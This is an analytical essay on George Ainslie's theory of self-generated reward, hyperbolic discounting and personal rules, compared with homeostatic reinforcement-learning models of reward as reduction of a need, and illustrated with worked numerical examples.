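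Many goals also concern futures that the person has never experienced, such as retirement or heaven, whereas secondary reward in the laboratory develops through repeated pairings. A defender of reinforcement can again appeal to generalisation, since retirement has something in common with a long weekend. But some imagined futures have value even when the person does not believe in them. People savour a holiday they know they will never take, and dread an animal they know is harmless. A learner that multiplied the value of the holiday by its probability would get zero, so the enjoyment must come from the imagining itself.

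Dread is a problem for the theory because it is odd that anyone would choose to generate it. Ainslie suggests that attending to a painful thought brings a brief reward, followed by a longer period of reduced reward. A hyperbolic discounter gives the immediate reward so much weight that she returns to the thought even though it leaves her worse off. This would explain why worries are so persistent. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because any thought that holds a person's attention must then, by definition, bring some reward.

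### What twenty years of waiting does to a reward

The third argument concerns delay. A botanist starts work on a complete guide to the mosses of her country, which will take her twenty years. If the finished book is worth 100, the hyperbolic formula gives its value tonight as 100/(1 + 7,305k), because twenty years contain about 7,305 days. The result depends almost entirely on k:

| Daily rate k | A person with this rate would | Value now of 100 due in twenty years |
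|---|---|---|
| 1,440 | find three biscuits in two minutes equal to one now | 0.00001 |
| 1 | find 100 tomorrow equal to 50 today | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | find 100 in about three years equal to 50 today | 12 |
| 0.0004 | find $10,000 in ten years equal to about $4,000 today | 25 |

Suppose that an evening of television is worth 5. If the discount rate k is 0.001 or less, the book is worth more than television even after discounting, and endogenous reward isn't needed to explain why she chooses it. If k is 1, the book has almost no influence on what she does tonight. The argument from delay therefore depends on the case for a steep discount rate.

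Ainslie distinguishes choices about money from choices about comfort. A person who prefers $100 next year to $50 now will be just as comfortable tonight either way. People seem far less patient when their comfort is at stake. Ainslie cites adults who would not wait two minutes to triple a snack, which implies a discount rate (k) of more than 1 per minute, or 1,440 per day. The choices people report about money ten years away imply a k of about 0.0004 per day. The first rate is more than three million times the second. Ainslie concludes that answers about the distant future do not come from the same discounting process. He thinks people imagine the future and then apply a discount that seems fitting. This would also explain why k varies several hundredfold between people but less than tenfold between animals of one species.

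The botanist gives up comfort when she sits down to work tired, so the steep rate may be the relevant one. But a rate measured over two minutes is a poor guide to choices over twenty years, a delay five million times as long. The wide spread in k could also mean that there is no single rate and that impatience depends on the reward. In that case, the top row of the table, which covers snacks, is weak evidence about books.

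People can also resist temptation by deciding about many occasions at once, which Ainslie calls *bundling*. A dieter who sees tonight's cake as a test of whether she will eat cake on every future night is choosing between two whole series of rewards. If she chooses once between 60 today and 100 tomorrow, with k = 1 per day, the smaller reward is worth 60 to her now and the larger one only 50. If the same choice comes up on four days in a row and she decides for all four now, the larger rewards are worth more, because they add up to 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3 and the smaller ones to 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125. Exponential discounting would not produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the two series the same however many choices she adds.

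Bundling works well over days, but Ainslie doubts that it works for what he calls the far future, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose each evening of study brings a separate reward of 100 twenty years later, while an evening of television is worth 5 immediately, and k is still 1. The botanist would have to treat about 4,100 evenings, or eleven years, as a single decision before studying was worth more than television.

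He infers that a distant goal must be rewarding in the present. Imagining the finished book must itself be rewarding enough to compete with television, and this reward can't come from the book. Even if people discount future rewards steeply, the inference supports only half of his theory. It shows that something must reward the botanist tonight, but that could be inborn curiosity or a colleague's praise rather than a reward she generates herself.

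If Ainslie is right, the pull of a distant goal is also less secure than it feels. On his account, a person who thinks a future good is "really" worth her present sacrifice has built up that worth herself through years of taking an interest in it. Its worth to her can drift or collapse, just as devotion to a team or a romance can. Gambling and drugs can speed the collapse by offering a more intense reward for the same attention.

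### Two rewards from one activity

Ainslie argues that useful work gives most people better occasions for endogenous reward than games and fantasies do, even though nothing outside interferes with play. A purely invented rule is easy to change. A person who has promised herself a thrill whenever she sees a red car will be tempted to count orange ones when she is bored. Steps towards a practical goal are harder to fake, because she cannot simply decide that she has taken them. They also stand out from the countless alternatives she might make up, a quality Ainslie calls singularity.

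One activity then carries two rewards, and behaviour follows their sum. An evening of work gives the botanist the discounted value of the finished book plus whatever she gets from identifying a specimen tonight. If the identification is worth 6 to her, she works at any discount rate k, since television is worth only 5. If she is tired of mosses and it is worth only 3, her choice depends on the rate. With k at 1 the total is 3.014 and she watches television, while with k at 0.001 it is 15 and she works. An observer could tell people with these two rates apart only when their interest in the work was low, because both would work when it was high.

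The two rewards can also diverge. A student may come to prefer good marks in a subject to knowing it, and a dealer may prefer acquiring valuables to selling them. Ainslie describes shoppers who stock up on a food at a good price and then eat it even when they are sick of it, because leaving it would mean admitting that it was no bargain. The food made bargain hunting a serious activity, and the hunting then became the main source of reward.

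Endogenous reward needs delay and surprise to restore appetite, while practical success calls for the shortest route. Someone who always arrives at the station with seconds to spare may tell herself that she is using her time efficiently, when she is also gambling against the clock. Seeing the risk as a game would reduce the thrill to that of a game, so she has a motive not to notice. Ainslie extends the point to whole lives, noting that the experiences people say gave their life meaning often involved massive obstacles that they would never deliberately seek again.

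This part of the theory is hard to test. If people have a reason to overlook their endogenous reward, their reports about it are weak evidence. Ainslie's indicator is stubborn irrationality, a wasteful choice that a person repeats even after argument, reflection and experience. But ordinary learning theory also explains stubborn behaviour, through uncertain, intermittent rewards, so the indicator does not distinguish between the two explanations.

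The botanist's retirement raises the same difficulty. Ainslie says that an activity loses most of its value as an occasion once the person no longer sees it as useful, which predicts that her interest will fade if nobody needs her guide. But he makes exceptions for activities that rest on an equally good claim, such as a hallowed cultural duty or a long-standing habit. He adds in a note that collecting a particular object can become singular after years of practice, which predicts that she will carry on. Both outcomes are plausible, and the theory would be stronger if it gave a way to tell in advance which to expect.

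### Beliefs that compete like currencies

Mastery of a science and salvation can't be observed directly, so people who pursue such goals need a proxy, something observable that stands in for the goal. A botanist might count the species she can identify without a book. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that a proxy can become a goal in its own right if it makes a good enough story.

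He compares proxies and beliefs to *fiat currencies*, money that isn't backed by gold and keeps its value only while the issuer limits the supply. Similarly, a belief that rewards a person in imagination must be protected from overuse, even though it doesn't need to predict any outside reward. This protection comes from legibility, or how clearly a person can read the proxy, and from singularity, which can come from a unique argument, a rare coincidence or the word of an authority. His examples include the belief that eating or avoiding a certain food is morally good, the belief that a conspiracy is out to corrupt our children, and an owner's belief that Matisse painted the picture she bought. The owner enjoys the painting more than she would an equally good one by an unknown artist, and an expert's certificate keeps her from simply deciding that all her pictures are by Matisse.

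On this account, the same process sustains a science and a conspiracy theory, but science has an advantage because the best occasions for reward are events beyond a person's control, such as an experiment that might fail. A scientist who lets results decide when she may feel triumphant has a source of reward that she cannot easily weaken, and her beliefs stay tied to the facts as a side effect. Ainslie does not develop this point in his 2024 commentary, though it follows from what he wrote in 2013.

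In the commentary, Ainslie also distinguishes goals from addictions. Both work through the same reward process, so he separates them by whether the preference lasts. A proxy that a person prefers only temporarily, such as a drug she wants tonight and regrets tomorrow, has hijacked her choices, while a goal is an objective that survives temporary preferences. This test matches one requirement for a stable goal, that it survive temptation. Oddly, it also means that a lifelong devotion that ruins a person's health is a normal goal so long as she never wavers.

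### How much of it is inborn?

In a comment on Murayama and Jach's work, Ainslie argued that if gaining information is a reward, it should behave like rewards in other settings, change in its effect over time, and depend on some kind of appetite. Murayama and Jach agree that their approach has to explain the computations behind endogenous reward, but they do not endorse Ainslie's theory. They point to existing studies of how the value of information changes over time, and say that "we still know little" about the rest, including appetite, on which his theory depends most.

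A deeper objection is that inborn tendencies may explain much of what Ainslie attributes to free choice. He raised it himself in a 2019 note added to the 2013 paper. People treat a companion's smile as an occasion for reward, perhaps because the brain is innately ready to respond to smiles. Ainslie grants that many rewards that look endogenous will turn out to have such an inborn component. But he holds that only the readiness is inborn, and that the person still decides what the smile is worth to her. For example, she can share a rival's happiness or resent it. He compares the inborn part to a groove in a slate, and says the writer may find it rewarding to steer the chalk out of the groove.

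The strength of this answer depends on how much inborn tendencies determine what people find rewarding. Ainslie notes that animals hoard because instinct makes hoarding immediately rewarding, and that hoarding may still be fun for people. A stamp collector's pleasure in a fifth copy, though it looks arbitrary, could then come more from an old instinct than from any interest she has built up. Fans may likewise draw on an inborn readiness to side with a group. If most lasting pursuits depend on a few such tendencies, a short list of built-in rewards, each open to many objects, would explain them nearly as well as a general power to assign reward. Ainslie's theory is the better explanation when people care intensely about things that match no inborn tendency, and when two people with the same tendencies give the same event opposite values.

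## How self-generated reward could keep its worth

If a person can attach reward to almost anything, she should not need the thing itself. For example, if a botanist generates her own feeling of triumph when she names a moss, she should be able to feel it without naming one. Ainslie (2006), in *Emotion*, remarks that economics deals with choice among limited resources, and that economists have mostly ignored internal processes available at will because it is hard even to conceive of choosing among them.

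If producing reward is a behaviour, as Ainslie holds, self-reward should keep strengthening itself. Nothing else could compete with it for long, because it is effortless and immediate and never fails. People would behave like rats that work vigorously for electrical stimulation of the brain, but without needing an electrode. Goals would also become pointless. A chess player who trained for ten years to win a tournament would get nothing from winning that she could not have given herself at the start.

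People daydream, but few spend all their time doing it. Conventional theory explains this by holding that only outside events provide reward, while Ainslie explains it by the limits of appetite.

### Why constant self-reward pays badly

An invented example shows what this answer requires. Suppose a person's appetite for some self-made pleasure starts at 0, grows by 0.1 an hour and stops growing at 1. Taking the reward, which Ainslie calls harvesting, returns the appetite to 0. The size of the reward is the square of the appetite just before harvesting, so harvesting at 0.5 yields a quarter as much reward as harvesting at 1.

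| Time between harvests | Appetite at harvest | Reward per harvest | Reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 0.0017 | 0.000003 | 0.0002 |
| One hour | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Five hours | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ten hours | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Someone who rewards herself every minute gets about a six-hundredth as much each time as she would if she waited ten hours. Self-reward does not take over, because almost no reward follows it to strengthen it.

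The square in this example is essential. If the reward from a harvest equaled the appetite it used up, ten hourly harvests of 0.1 would add up to the same as one harvest of 1. Appetite would still limit the total, but waiting would not increase it, and the botanist would get as much reward from the armchair as from the moss. Ainslie's answer therefore requires reward to rise more than in proportion to appetite. He implies this when he writes that taking reward entirely at will "spoils the harvest almost immediately", but he offers no measured curve. The nearest thing to evidence is an experiment he cites in which people enjoyed a gift more when it was left unexplained than when the experimenters satisfied their curiosity at once. That fits the idea that waiting adds to the total, though the experiment concerns one small pleasure that came from outside.

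Hyperbolic discounting makes it hard for people to wait, even when waiting would bring more reward. With a discount rate of k = 1 per hour, at hour zero the full harvest ten hours away is worth 1/(1 + 10) = 0.09 and a half-full harvest five hours away is worth 0.25/(1 + 5) = 0.04, so the person plans to wait for the full one. At hour five, the half-full harvest is worth 0.25 and the full harvest is worth 1/(1 + 5) = 0.17, so she takes the half-full one. If she does this every time, she gets half the reward per hour that she could have had.

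She would have the same problem with a full refrigerator, but she could lock it or eat only at set hours. Ainslie thinks people can control their consumption of outside rewards fairly easily but cannot control thinking ahead. A reader who gives the last chapter of a detective novel to a friend will still keep guessing who did it. The best remedy is to tie the reward to an event that a person can neither hurry nor predict, such as the turn of a card or the result of a match. Ainslie speculates that children discover this before they start school, when they live largely in fantasy.

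This is also his answer to the charge that goals would be pointless if people could reward themselves. The chess player could in principle congratulate herself at any time, but a feeling she can have at any time is worth very little. The tournament limits when she has it. The impatience that threatens her long-range aims therefore also gives her a reason to have them.

Ainslie's argument, however, requires a kind of impatience that makes people abandon plans they made for good reasons, and a hyperbolic curve alone does not establish this. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives such a curve for an agent that maximizes its reward per unit of time. When nothing outside a pursuit gives any reward, this agent values a reward r after a time t at r/(1 + t/T), where T is the time it spends outside the pursuit. This is the usual hyperbolic formula with k = 1/T. Yet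 the agent would wait the full ten hours in the example, because doing so gives it the most reward per hour.

Some commentators on a summary of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* doubted that hyperbolic discounting exists. Ainslie replied in *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics* (2005). Picoeconomics is his name for the study of bargaining between a person's successive motivational states. He called the evidence for hyperbolic discounting overwhelming, which now looks too confident given the later experiments on difficult arithmetic and the mixed results from studies with real delays.

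### Cheating at solitaire

Solitaire shows the mechanism in isolation because there is no opponent, no money at stake and nobody watching. A player who wants to win and is one card short could move that card illegally, but something usually stops her.

According to Ainslie, the player has a stake in the game, which is the interest she has built up by playing honestly. If she cheats, she knows she will win whatever the cards are, and the suspense disappears. She soon learns that cheating makes the game unimportant.

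In the example with appetite, if a game takes an hour and honest play wins one game in ten at random, she gets about 0.054 of reward an hour. This is less than 0.1 because some wins come before her appetite has recovered. If she cheats to win every game, she gets 0.01 an hour.

The timing of the penalty matters as much as its size. A steep discounter would ignore a loss that came a year later, but a win obtained by cheating is disappointing immediately. Playing solitaire honestly is therefore much easier than keeping to a diet, because breaking a diet doesn't make the cake taste worse. But Ainslie cites no experiment on card players, and people who occasionally cheat at solitaire do keep playing. A single illegal move at hour five would still bring the player 0.25. She loses by it only if it changes how she plays later games or how much she cares about them.

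### Tonight as one of many evenings

The dieter who sees one slice of cake as a test of all her future evenings is in a similar position. Her method, bundling, also works when the choices are further apart. Suppose a person can have 60 today or 100 tomorrow, and the same choice recurs every three days. With k = 1 per day, she takes the 60 if she considers today alone. If she makes five choices together, the larger rewards are worth 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1 + 7.1 = 98.7 and the smaller ones 60 + 15 + 8.6 + 6 + 4.6 = 94.2, so she waits.

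| Choices decided together | 60 each time, hyperbolic | 100 each time, hyperbolic | 60 each time, exponential | 100 each time, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 63.1 | 38.7 |

The ranking of the hyperbolic totals reverses because the extra wait for the larger reward reduces its value greatly in the first choice but only slightly in the later ones. The ratio between the exponential totals stays the same throughout.

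Ainslie (2015), in an article on the anomalies that behavioural economists study, compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they keep cooperating. Here the players are the same person on different days. She cannot punish herself for what she did last Tuesday, but she can use it to predict what she will do next Tuesday. Ainslie calls the line she draws between cooperating and betraying a *personal rule*, such as "I work on the guide every weekday evening". A higher-order goal such as mastering a science can then stabilise behaviour by giving her a basis for deciding which evenings belong to the same series.

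She would do best, though, to break the rule just once. If she takes 60 today and still waits on the other four occasions, the total is 60 + 48.7 = 108.7, which is more than she gets by always waiting. The rule holds only if a lapse today changes what she expects to do later. Suppose that if she keeps the rule today, she will always keep it, and that if the rule collapses, she will take the 60 every time. A lapse then leaves her worse off on average only if the risk of collapse is above 69%. With ten choices in view, the threshold falls to 44%. Large goals have an advantage here because the more evenings a person believes are at stake, the less risk it takes to deter her.

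Nothing so far prevents her from deciding that today doesn't count. Ainslie discusses this problem using a story from the economist Richard Thaler, who won $300 in a football lottery. Someone suggested that he invest the money and raise his lifetime income by $20 a year. This seems absurd because people keep a mental account for small windfalls and let themselves spend whatever is in it. Ainslie asks why they don't call far more of their income a windfall. He answers that lottery wins are so rare that spending one sets no precedent, whereas someone who relabels her salary as a windfall learns that she will do it again.

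This answer works well for lotteries but less well for evenings. She can safely make an exception for her birthday, which comes once a year and can't be moved, but an exception for hard days is dangerous because she decides what counts as hard. Hundreds of other excuses fall between these two, and the only person judging whether each would set a precedent is the one who wants the evening off. The theory explains why she has a motive to judge strictly, but it does not show that this motive will be stronger than her wish for the evening off on a given night.

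Ainslie gave a fuller account in *Willpower with and without effort*, a 2021 target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He separates resolve, which relies on seeing a choice as a test case, from suppression, which means keeping one's attention off the temptation. He considers suppression unstable and thinks consistent long-term choice depends on resolve. Successful resolve can eventually feel like an effortless habit.

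Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction but maintain that all resolve takes effort, and that the effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. Much of this disagreement is about words, since Ainslie also regards such habits as a result of resolve. But it matters for lasting goals whether a habit still depends on what a lapse would put at risk. If the botanist's habit does, we would expect her to slacken once she is convinced that a free evening would change nothing. If it has become independent, she could take the evening off and return to her mosses the next day, even with no rule to protect.

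*Willpower is overrated*, another of the commentaries, cites studies of daily life in which people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time, though other studies found higher success rates. Failing about half the time is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each lapse sets a precedent, because few rules should survive so many lapses. Ainslie's distinction between suppression and resolve could explain the failures if most of these attempts were suppression, but to test this fairly, researchers would need to identify which one people were using at the time.

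Hyperbolic discounting may also not deserve such a central place in the theory. Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, doubts that it accounts for nearly all of resolve. He is not a hostile critic, since Ainslie counts him among the few economists who have modelled personal rules. Ainslie himself reports that about half of the individual adults studied made financial choices that fitted exponential curves better. He thinks that these adults were hyperbolic discounters as children and have learned to compensate. Bundling would have this effect, because summed hyperbolic curves come close to exponential ones. But if the theory allows for both kinds of adult, data on adults' financial choices can hardly count against it, and it has to be tested mostly on evidence from children and animals.

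In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) found no apparent disagreement among the commentators that people discount hyperbolically. Some thought other models would predict the same behaviour. For instance, a person might discount a delayed reward because it may never arrive, or she might have a "hot" system for evaluating rewards that takes over when she is aroused. Ainslie had already argued in his target article that arousal cannot be the whole explanation, because people also procrastinate over dull paperwork and make impulsive choices about sums of money that are months away.

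In *Shaping your past selves*, a 2005 commentary from the earlier round, Peijnenburg proposes that an action can shape a person's past as well as set a precedent for her future. A botanist who finishes her guide turns twenty years of evenings into work on a book. If she gives up in the nineteenth year, they become notes for a book that does not exist. The longer she has worked on the guide, the more reason this gives her to continue. Bundling alone does not have this effect, because fewer future choices are at stake as she gets older. Economists' usual warning against counting sunk costs has less force if part of what she enjoys tonight is the sense of what those evenings were for.

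### Singularity, texture and wear

The birthday makes a safe exception, and a home win a good occasion for joy, because both have what Ainslie calls *singularity*, a combination of how rare an event is and how much it stands out from more common ones. In baseball, pitchers seldom hit the ball well, so a hit by a pitcher causes more excitement than a hit by a fielder. Announcers try to make ordinary plays singular with statistics, though each statistic is worth less as they produce more of them. They might point out, for example, that a hit is the season's first by a left-handed batter against this pitcher.

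In an earlier commentary, Ainslie (2007) applied the word "uniqueness" to imagined futures. He proposed that an imagined future can compete with present temptations if it arouses emotion now, and that its power to do so depends on how unique it is as an occasion rather than on how accurate it is. A person could therefore devote her life to an improbable future because it is distinctive, while feeling little about a more accurate but vaguer forecast.

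Researchers can measure how rare an event is in advance by counting, but it is harder to measure how much it stands out. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally improbable, yet only a few thrill a player, because she groups the rest together as "nothing special". The theory contains no rule for how people group events, and if a psychologist calls an occasion singular because someone got excited about it, its singularity can't explain the excitement. The problem is smaller where the odds are known. Ainslie cites research on gambles in which less probable outcomes had more emotional impact. For hockey or botany, a researcher could ask people before a season began to rate how distinctive various events would be, then see whether the ratings predicted their excitement.

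Surprise matters for a related reason. A fan enjoys a recorded match less if she knows the score, and even less if she has already seen it. Someone who watches the news once a day feels its impact more than someone who keeps a news channel on. In a 1960 review, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity attract attention. Ainslie points out that all four keep people from anticipating what comes next.

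Learning to anticipate causes habituation, the loss that rest cannot repair. So far, the appetite example includes only *satiation*, the temporary fall to 0 after each harvest. To add habituation, suppose that each repetition of the same story lowers the highest level her appetite can reach by 10%. After seven repetitions that level is 0.48, and a full harvest gives a reward of 0.23 instead of 1, however long she has waited. Rationing therefore keeps a pursuit rewarding only if something also supplies new material.

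Ainslie calls an activity's capacity to supply good occasions its *texture*. Activities with rich texture, such as a difficult puzzle or a close friendship, offer complicated occasions, and those with durable texture keep supplying good ones after they become familiar. Children enjoy noughts and crosses until they find that careful play always ends in a draw, and then they move on to draughts and perhaps to chess. A botanist's work can stay interesting because her answers keep raising new questions. The words of the believer's morning prayer never change, so the prayer should wear out unless they are as inexhaustible as great music or it becomes an occasion for thinking about something that does change.

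If people depend on outside texture, they should suffer when they lose it. Ainslie notes that prisoners find solitary confinement worse than the din of a cellblock, and that volunteers deprived of sensory input in experiments developed psychotic symptoms within hours. Both findings count against the idea that people can live comfortably on reward they make from nothing. But they are poor evidence that people need texture in particular, because prisoners in solitary also lose human company and the volunteers lost nearly all stimulation, and people may need these for other reasons.

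### Obstacles that people must not notice wanting

Efficiency can ruin a pursuit that depends on appetite. Suppose a colleague gives the botanist a key that names any moss in ten seconds. Her guide now progresses quickly, but she gets each answer before she has had time to wonder about it, like the hourly harvester in the table. She would enjoy the work more if the key left out some of the mosses.

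Tearing the pages out herself would not work, because she would recognise it as a game and lose much of the thrill, like the traveller who gambles on catching her train. Ainslie calls the usual solution *indirection*, in which people find a roundabout activity that they can believe is necessary and that brings the delays with it. He suggests that war veterans often have difficulty taking civilian life seriously for a related reason, since few civilian tasks involve obstacles as large and as plainly real as those of war.

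He cites an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues as evidence that people want a pretext. The experimenters promised students a chocolate for handing in paperwork, either nearby or fifteen minutes' walk away. When both places offered the same choice of chocolate, most students stayed nearby and sat idle. When one kind was available only at the distant place, most walked, whichever kind it was, although students liked the two equally. The walkers also reported a happier experience, but this comparison is weak because the students chose whether to walk, and happier people may have been more willing to. The effect of the pretext on their choices is more convincing, although it does not show that the pretext would have failed if they had seen through it.

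Many people openly want obstacles. Climbers pick a harder route up a mountain that has an easy path, and crossword solvers complain when a puzzle is too simple. A person seems to need to be unaware of her own motive only when an activity's importance depends on its usefulness. Even then, knowing her motive may do less harm than Ainslie supposes. A mathematician can sincerely say that she loves hard problems without coming to see her theorems as just a game.

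### Worry and gambling

Appetite is supposed to limit self-generated reward, but some people worry about their health every day for decades. Ainslie and Monterosso (2005) discuss the objection that if people select emotions for their rewards, they should not select negative ones. Ainslie holds that attending to a worry brings a brief reward, which explains why someone might return to the thought once. To explain why she still returns to it after twenty years, he adds that the appetites behind phobias, hypochondria and obsessional doubt fade much less than pleasant ones do. Sufferers have to avoid these appetites as they would a temptation, or use them, as people do when they enjoy a horror film.

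This addition is the least satisfactory part of his defence. Tiring kept self-reward from selecting itself without limit, and he does not explain why it should work for joy and fail for dread. He could perhaps say that each worry gives so little reward that it hardly uses up any appetite, but then a pleasant thought that gave equally little should also last indefinitely. Other psychologists dispute that dread fails to tire. Paul Silvia, who studies interest, thinks such feelings do weaken with repetition, and therapists who treat phobias by repeated exposure rely on something similar.

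In addictions that involve no drug, such as gambling, the same mechanism works on pleasant rewards. Ainslie argues that these activities work because they have excellent texture. A slot machine produces surprising outcomes every few seconds, and the player can't predict them or bring them about by wishing. The money gives her a reason to take the outcomes seriously. Ainslie compares the money to a MacGuffin, the object that everyone in a thriller is chasing, whose purpose is to keep the plot moving. Video game designers have achieved a similar pull by adjusting texture alone, and games that used to fill a few minutes now occupy players for days.

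Such activities differ from a science in the timing of their rewards. Some textures let interest grow for years, while others are intensely rewarding at first and leave a person emotionally worse off. Ainslie does not think there is a sharp boundary, and some writers speak of "positive addictions" such as playing an instrument. Gambling exposes a limit of his answer to the inflation objection. Appetite and occasions may prevent a person from living on imagined triumphs, but they don't ensure that she will use her appetite on anything she would approve of next week. A defender of ordinary reward learning can also explain gambling by the real money that arrives at unpredictable intervals, so a video game that pays no money is a better case for Ainslie.

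The arithmetic of personal rules helps to explain why such habits are hard to break. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, argues that people control unstable preferences best by treating their present choices as predictions of their later ones. A gambler who has broken her resolution many times no longer believes these predictions. If she expects to gamble on Thursday whatever she does today, staying home today gains her nothing later, and she again faces the single choice of 60 against 50. Similarly, a botanist may keep up her evenings of botany for years because each one is evidence that the next will follow, then stop suddenly when a few lapses convince her that it won't.

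People who no longer trust such predictions can use a cruder method. The programs Self-Control and Freedom lock people out of their own computers at times they have chosen in advance. Ainslie regards the programs' popularity as the most direct evidence that these activities create a problem of impulse control. It is better evidence than most people's accounts of their motives, because someone who installs such a program expects to want something later that she would prefer not to want.

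## The view that needs and goals determine what is rewarding

Ainslie relies on appetite to limit self-generated reward, but he gives no equation linking the two. Researchers who study bodily needs do have one. They think an organism calculates reward from the gap between its present state and the state it needs or wants to be in. Water is rewarding because the body is short of it, and it stops being rewarding when the shortage ends. Some of these researchers extend the idea to abstract goals. On their view, passing an exam rewards a student because she has set out to become a lawyer. If a lasting goal is a source of reward in this way, we still need to explain how the person came to have it.

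### Reward as the reduction of a need

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that whatever reduces a bodily need reinforces the behaviour that came before it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put this idea into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They describe the body by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a *set point*, the level the body tries to maintain. The *drive*, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points, and reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive:

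r = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

If there is only one variable, h can be its distance from the set point, and D = h² is a convenient choice of drive. Suppose a thirsty animal starts at h = 0.5, so its drive is 0.25. Crossing a hot field to reach a stream raises h to 0.7 and the drive to 0.49, so the reward for crossing is 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24, a punishment. Drinking until h = 0 then brings a reward of 0.49. The two rewards add up to 0.25, the drive the animal started with.

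Without discounting, any other route to h = 0 would have given the same total, because every drive along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

This is a telescoping sum, so the total would still be 0.25 if the animal let its thirst rise to h = 5 before drinking. It would lose 24.75 and then gain 25, although it might well die before it drank. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount the future to stay safe. With γ = 0.9 per step, crossing the field is worth −0.24 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.20, while letting thirst rise to 5 is worth −24.75 + 0.9 × 25 = −2.25. They prove that, for an animal that ends at its set point, total discounted reward equals D₀ − (1 − γ) × S, where S is the discounted sum of the drives along the way. An animal that maximises discounted reward therefore minimises its deviation from the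 set point. Although discounting makes distant aims harder to pursue, in this theory it keeps animals alive by keeping them close to their set points.

With several needs, the drive is the m-th root of the sum of the distances, each raised to the power n. If n = 4 and m = 2, a single need gives D = h² as before, and two needs give D = √(h₁⁴ + h₂⁴). An animal with a thirst of 0.5 and no hunger gets a reward of 0.25 from drinking its fill. If it also has a hunger of 0.8, the same drink reduces the drive only from 0.687 to 0.64, a reward of about 0.05. A strong need therefore makes satisfying a weaker one less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin remark that people do not play chess on an empty stomach, but keen players do miss meals to play. The theory could explain this only if chess satisfied some need of its own.

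The body takes time to absorb water, yet animals learn from a drink immediately. In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disabled that key and provided a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key. But when animals received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, regardless of how much came by each route. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and texture to estimate how much a drink will reduce the need, and calculates reward from that estimate. This would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy but has none.

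Hull's theory also had trouble explaining why animals act before they need anything. Each day for eight days, researchers gave rats a signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The fall in temperature faded over those days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated animal that learned from drive reduction did the same. Any theory of long-range goals has to allow for organisms that work to prevent a need they do not yet have.

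Two limits of the theory matter for lasting goals. To model overeating of very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a reward bonus that does not depend on need, and so accept that need is not the only source of reward. They also say that extending the theory to social rewards and novelty "remains a key challenge for the future". Later work has mostly dealt with bodily needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the theory to diet, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* to the appetite for salt.

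*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) corrected another weakness of the original theory. In that theory, the body's state changes only when the animal acts, so an animal that reached its set point once could stop acting for good. In the 2021 model, needs grow by themselves, so the simulated agent has to keep acting to meet them. Hunger organises behaviour for a lifetime because it keeps coming back, whereas a goal such as finishing a book would stop being rewarding once the writer reached it.

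### Why building an appetite does not pay

Keramati and Gutkin do not discuss self-generated reward, but their rule conflicts with Ainslie's account of it. In the earlier example of self-generated reward, appetite grew by 0.1 an hour up to 1, and the reward from a harvest was the square of the appetite. The drive D = h² has the same shape. The difference is that under drive reduction, the growth of the appetite counts as a loss:

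| Time between harvests | Reward from harvests in ten hours | Loss while appetite grows | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Five hours | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ten hours | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Any reward the person gains by waiting is offset by an equal loss beforehand. With discounting, she ends up worse off, because the loss comes before the relief. Her best policy would be to satisfy every appetite as soon as it appeared. She would never skip lunch to enjoy dinner more, or save the last chapter of a detective novel for the weekend.

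People do both, so for some appetites the relief must outweigh any discomfort of waiting, as Ainslie's account requires. He could point out that suspense, unlike thirst, is often pleasant while it lasts. Perhaps bodily needs follow Keramati and Gutkin's rule but the appetites for stories, games and puzzles do not.

A theorist could also change the rule so that relief counts as reward but growing need does not count as a loss. The animal in the hot field would then receive 0.49 instead of 0.25, and it could increase its reward by first walking in the sun until it was thirstier. This rule fits people who climb mountains for the pleasure of resting at the top, but an animal that treated all its needs this way would harm itself. Counting growing need as a loss prevents this. Researchers have tested what artificial agents do when they can reset their own needs.

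### How evolution could choose rewards

Several old findings suggest that some rewards do not depend on bodily needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe how hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach new spaces. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Unlike a secondary reward, exploration remained reinforcing without further pairing with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that these rewards evolved because exploring helped animals reproduce.

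They treat this as a search for the best reward function. Let F be an agent's *fitness*, a score for its whole life that stands in for reproductive success. The agent never sees F and learns instead from a built-in reward function. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average F across the environments the agent might be born into, and it may not be the one that rewards fitness directly.

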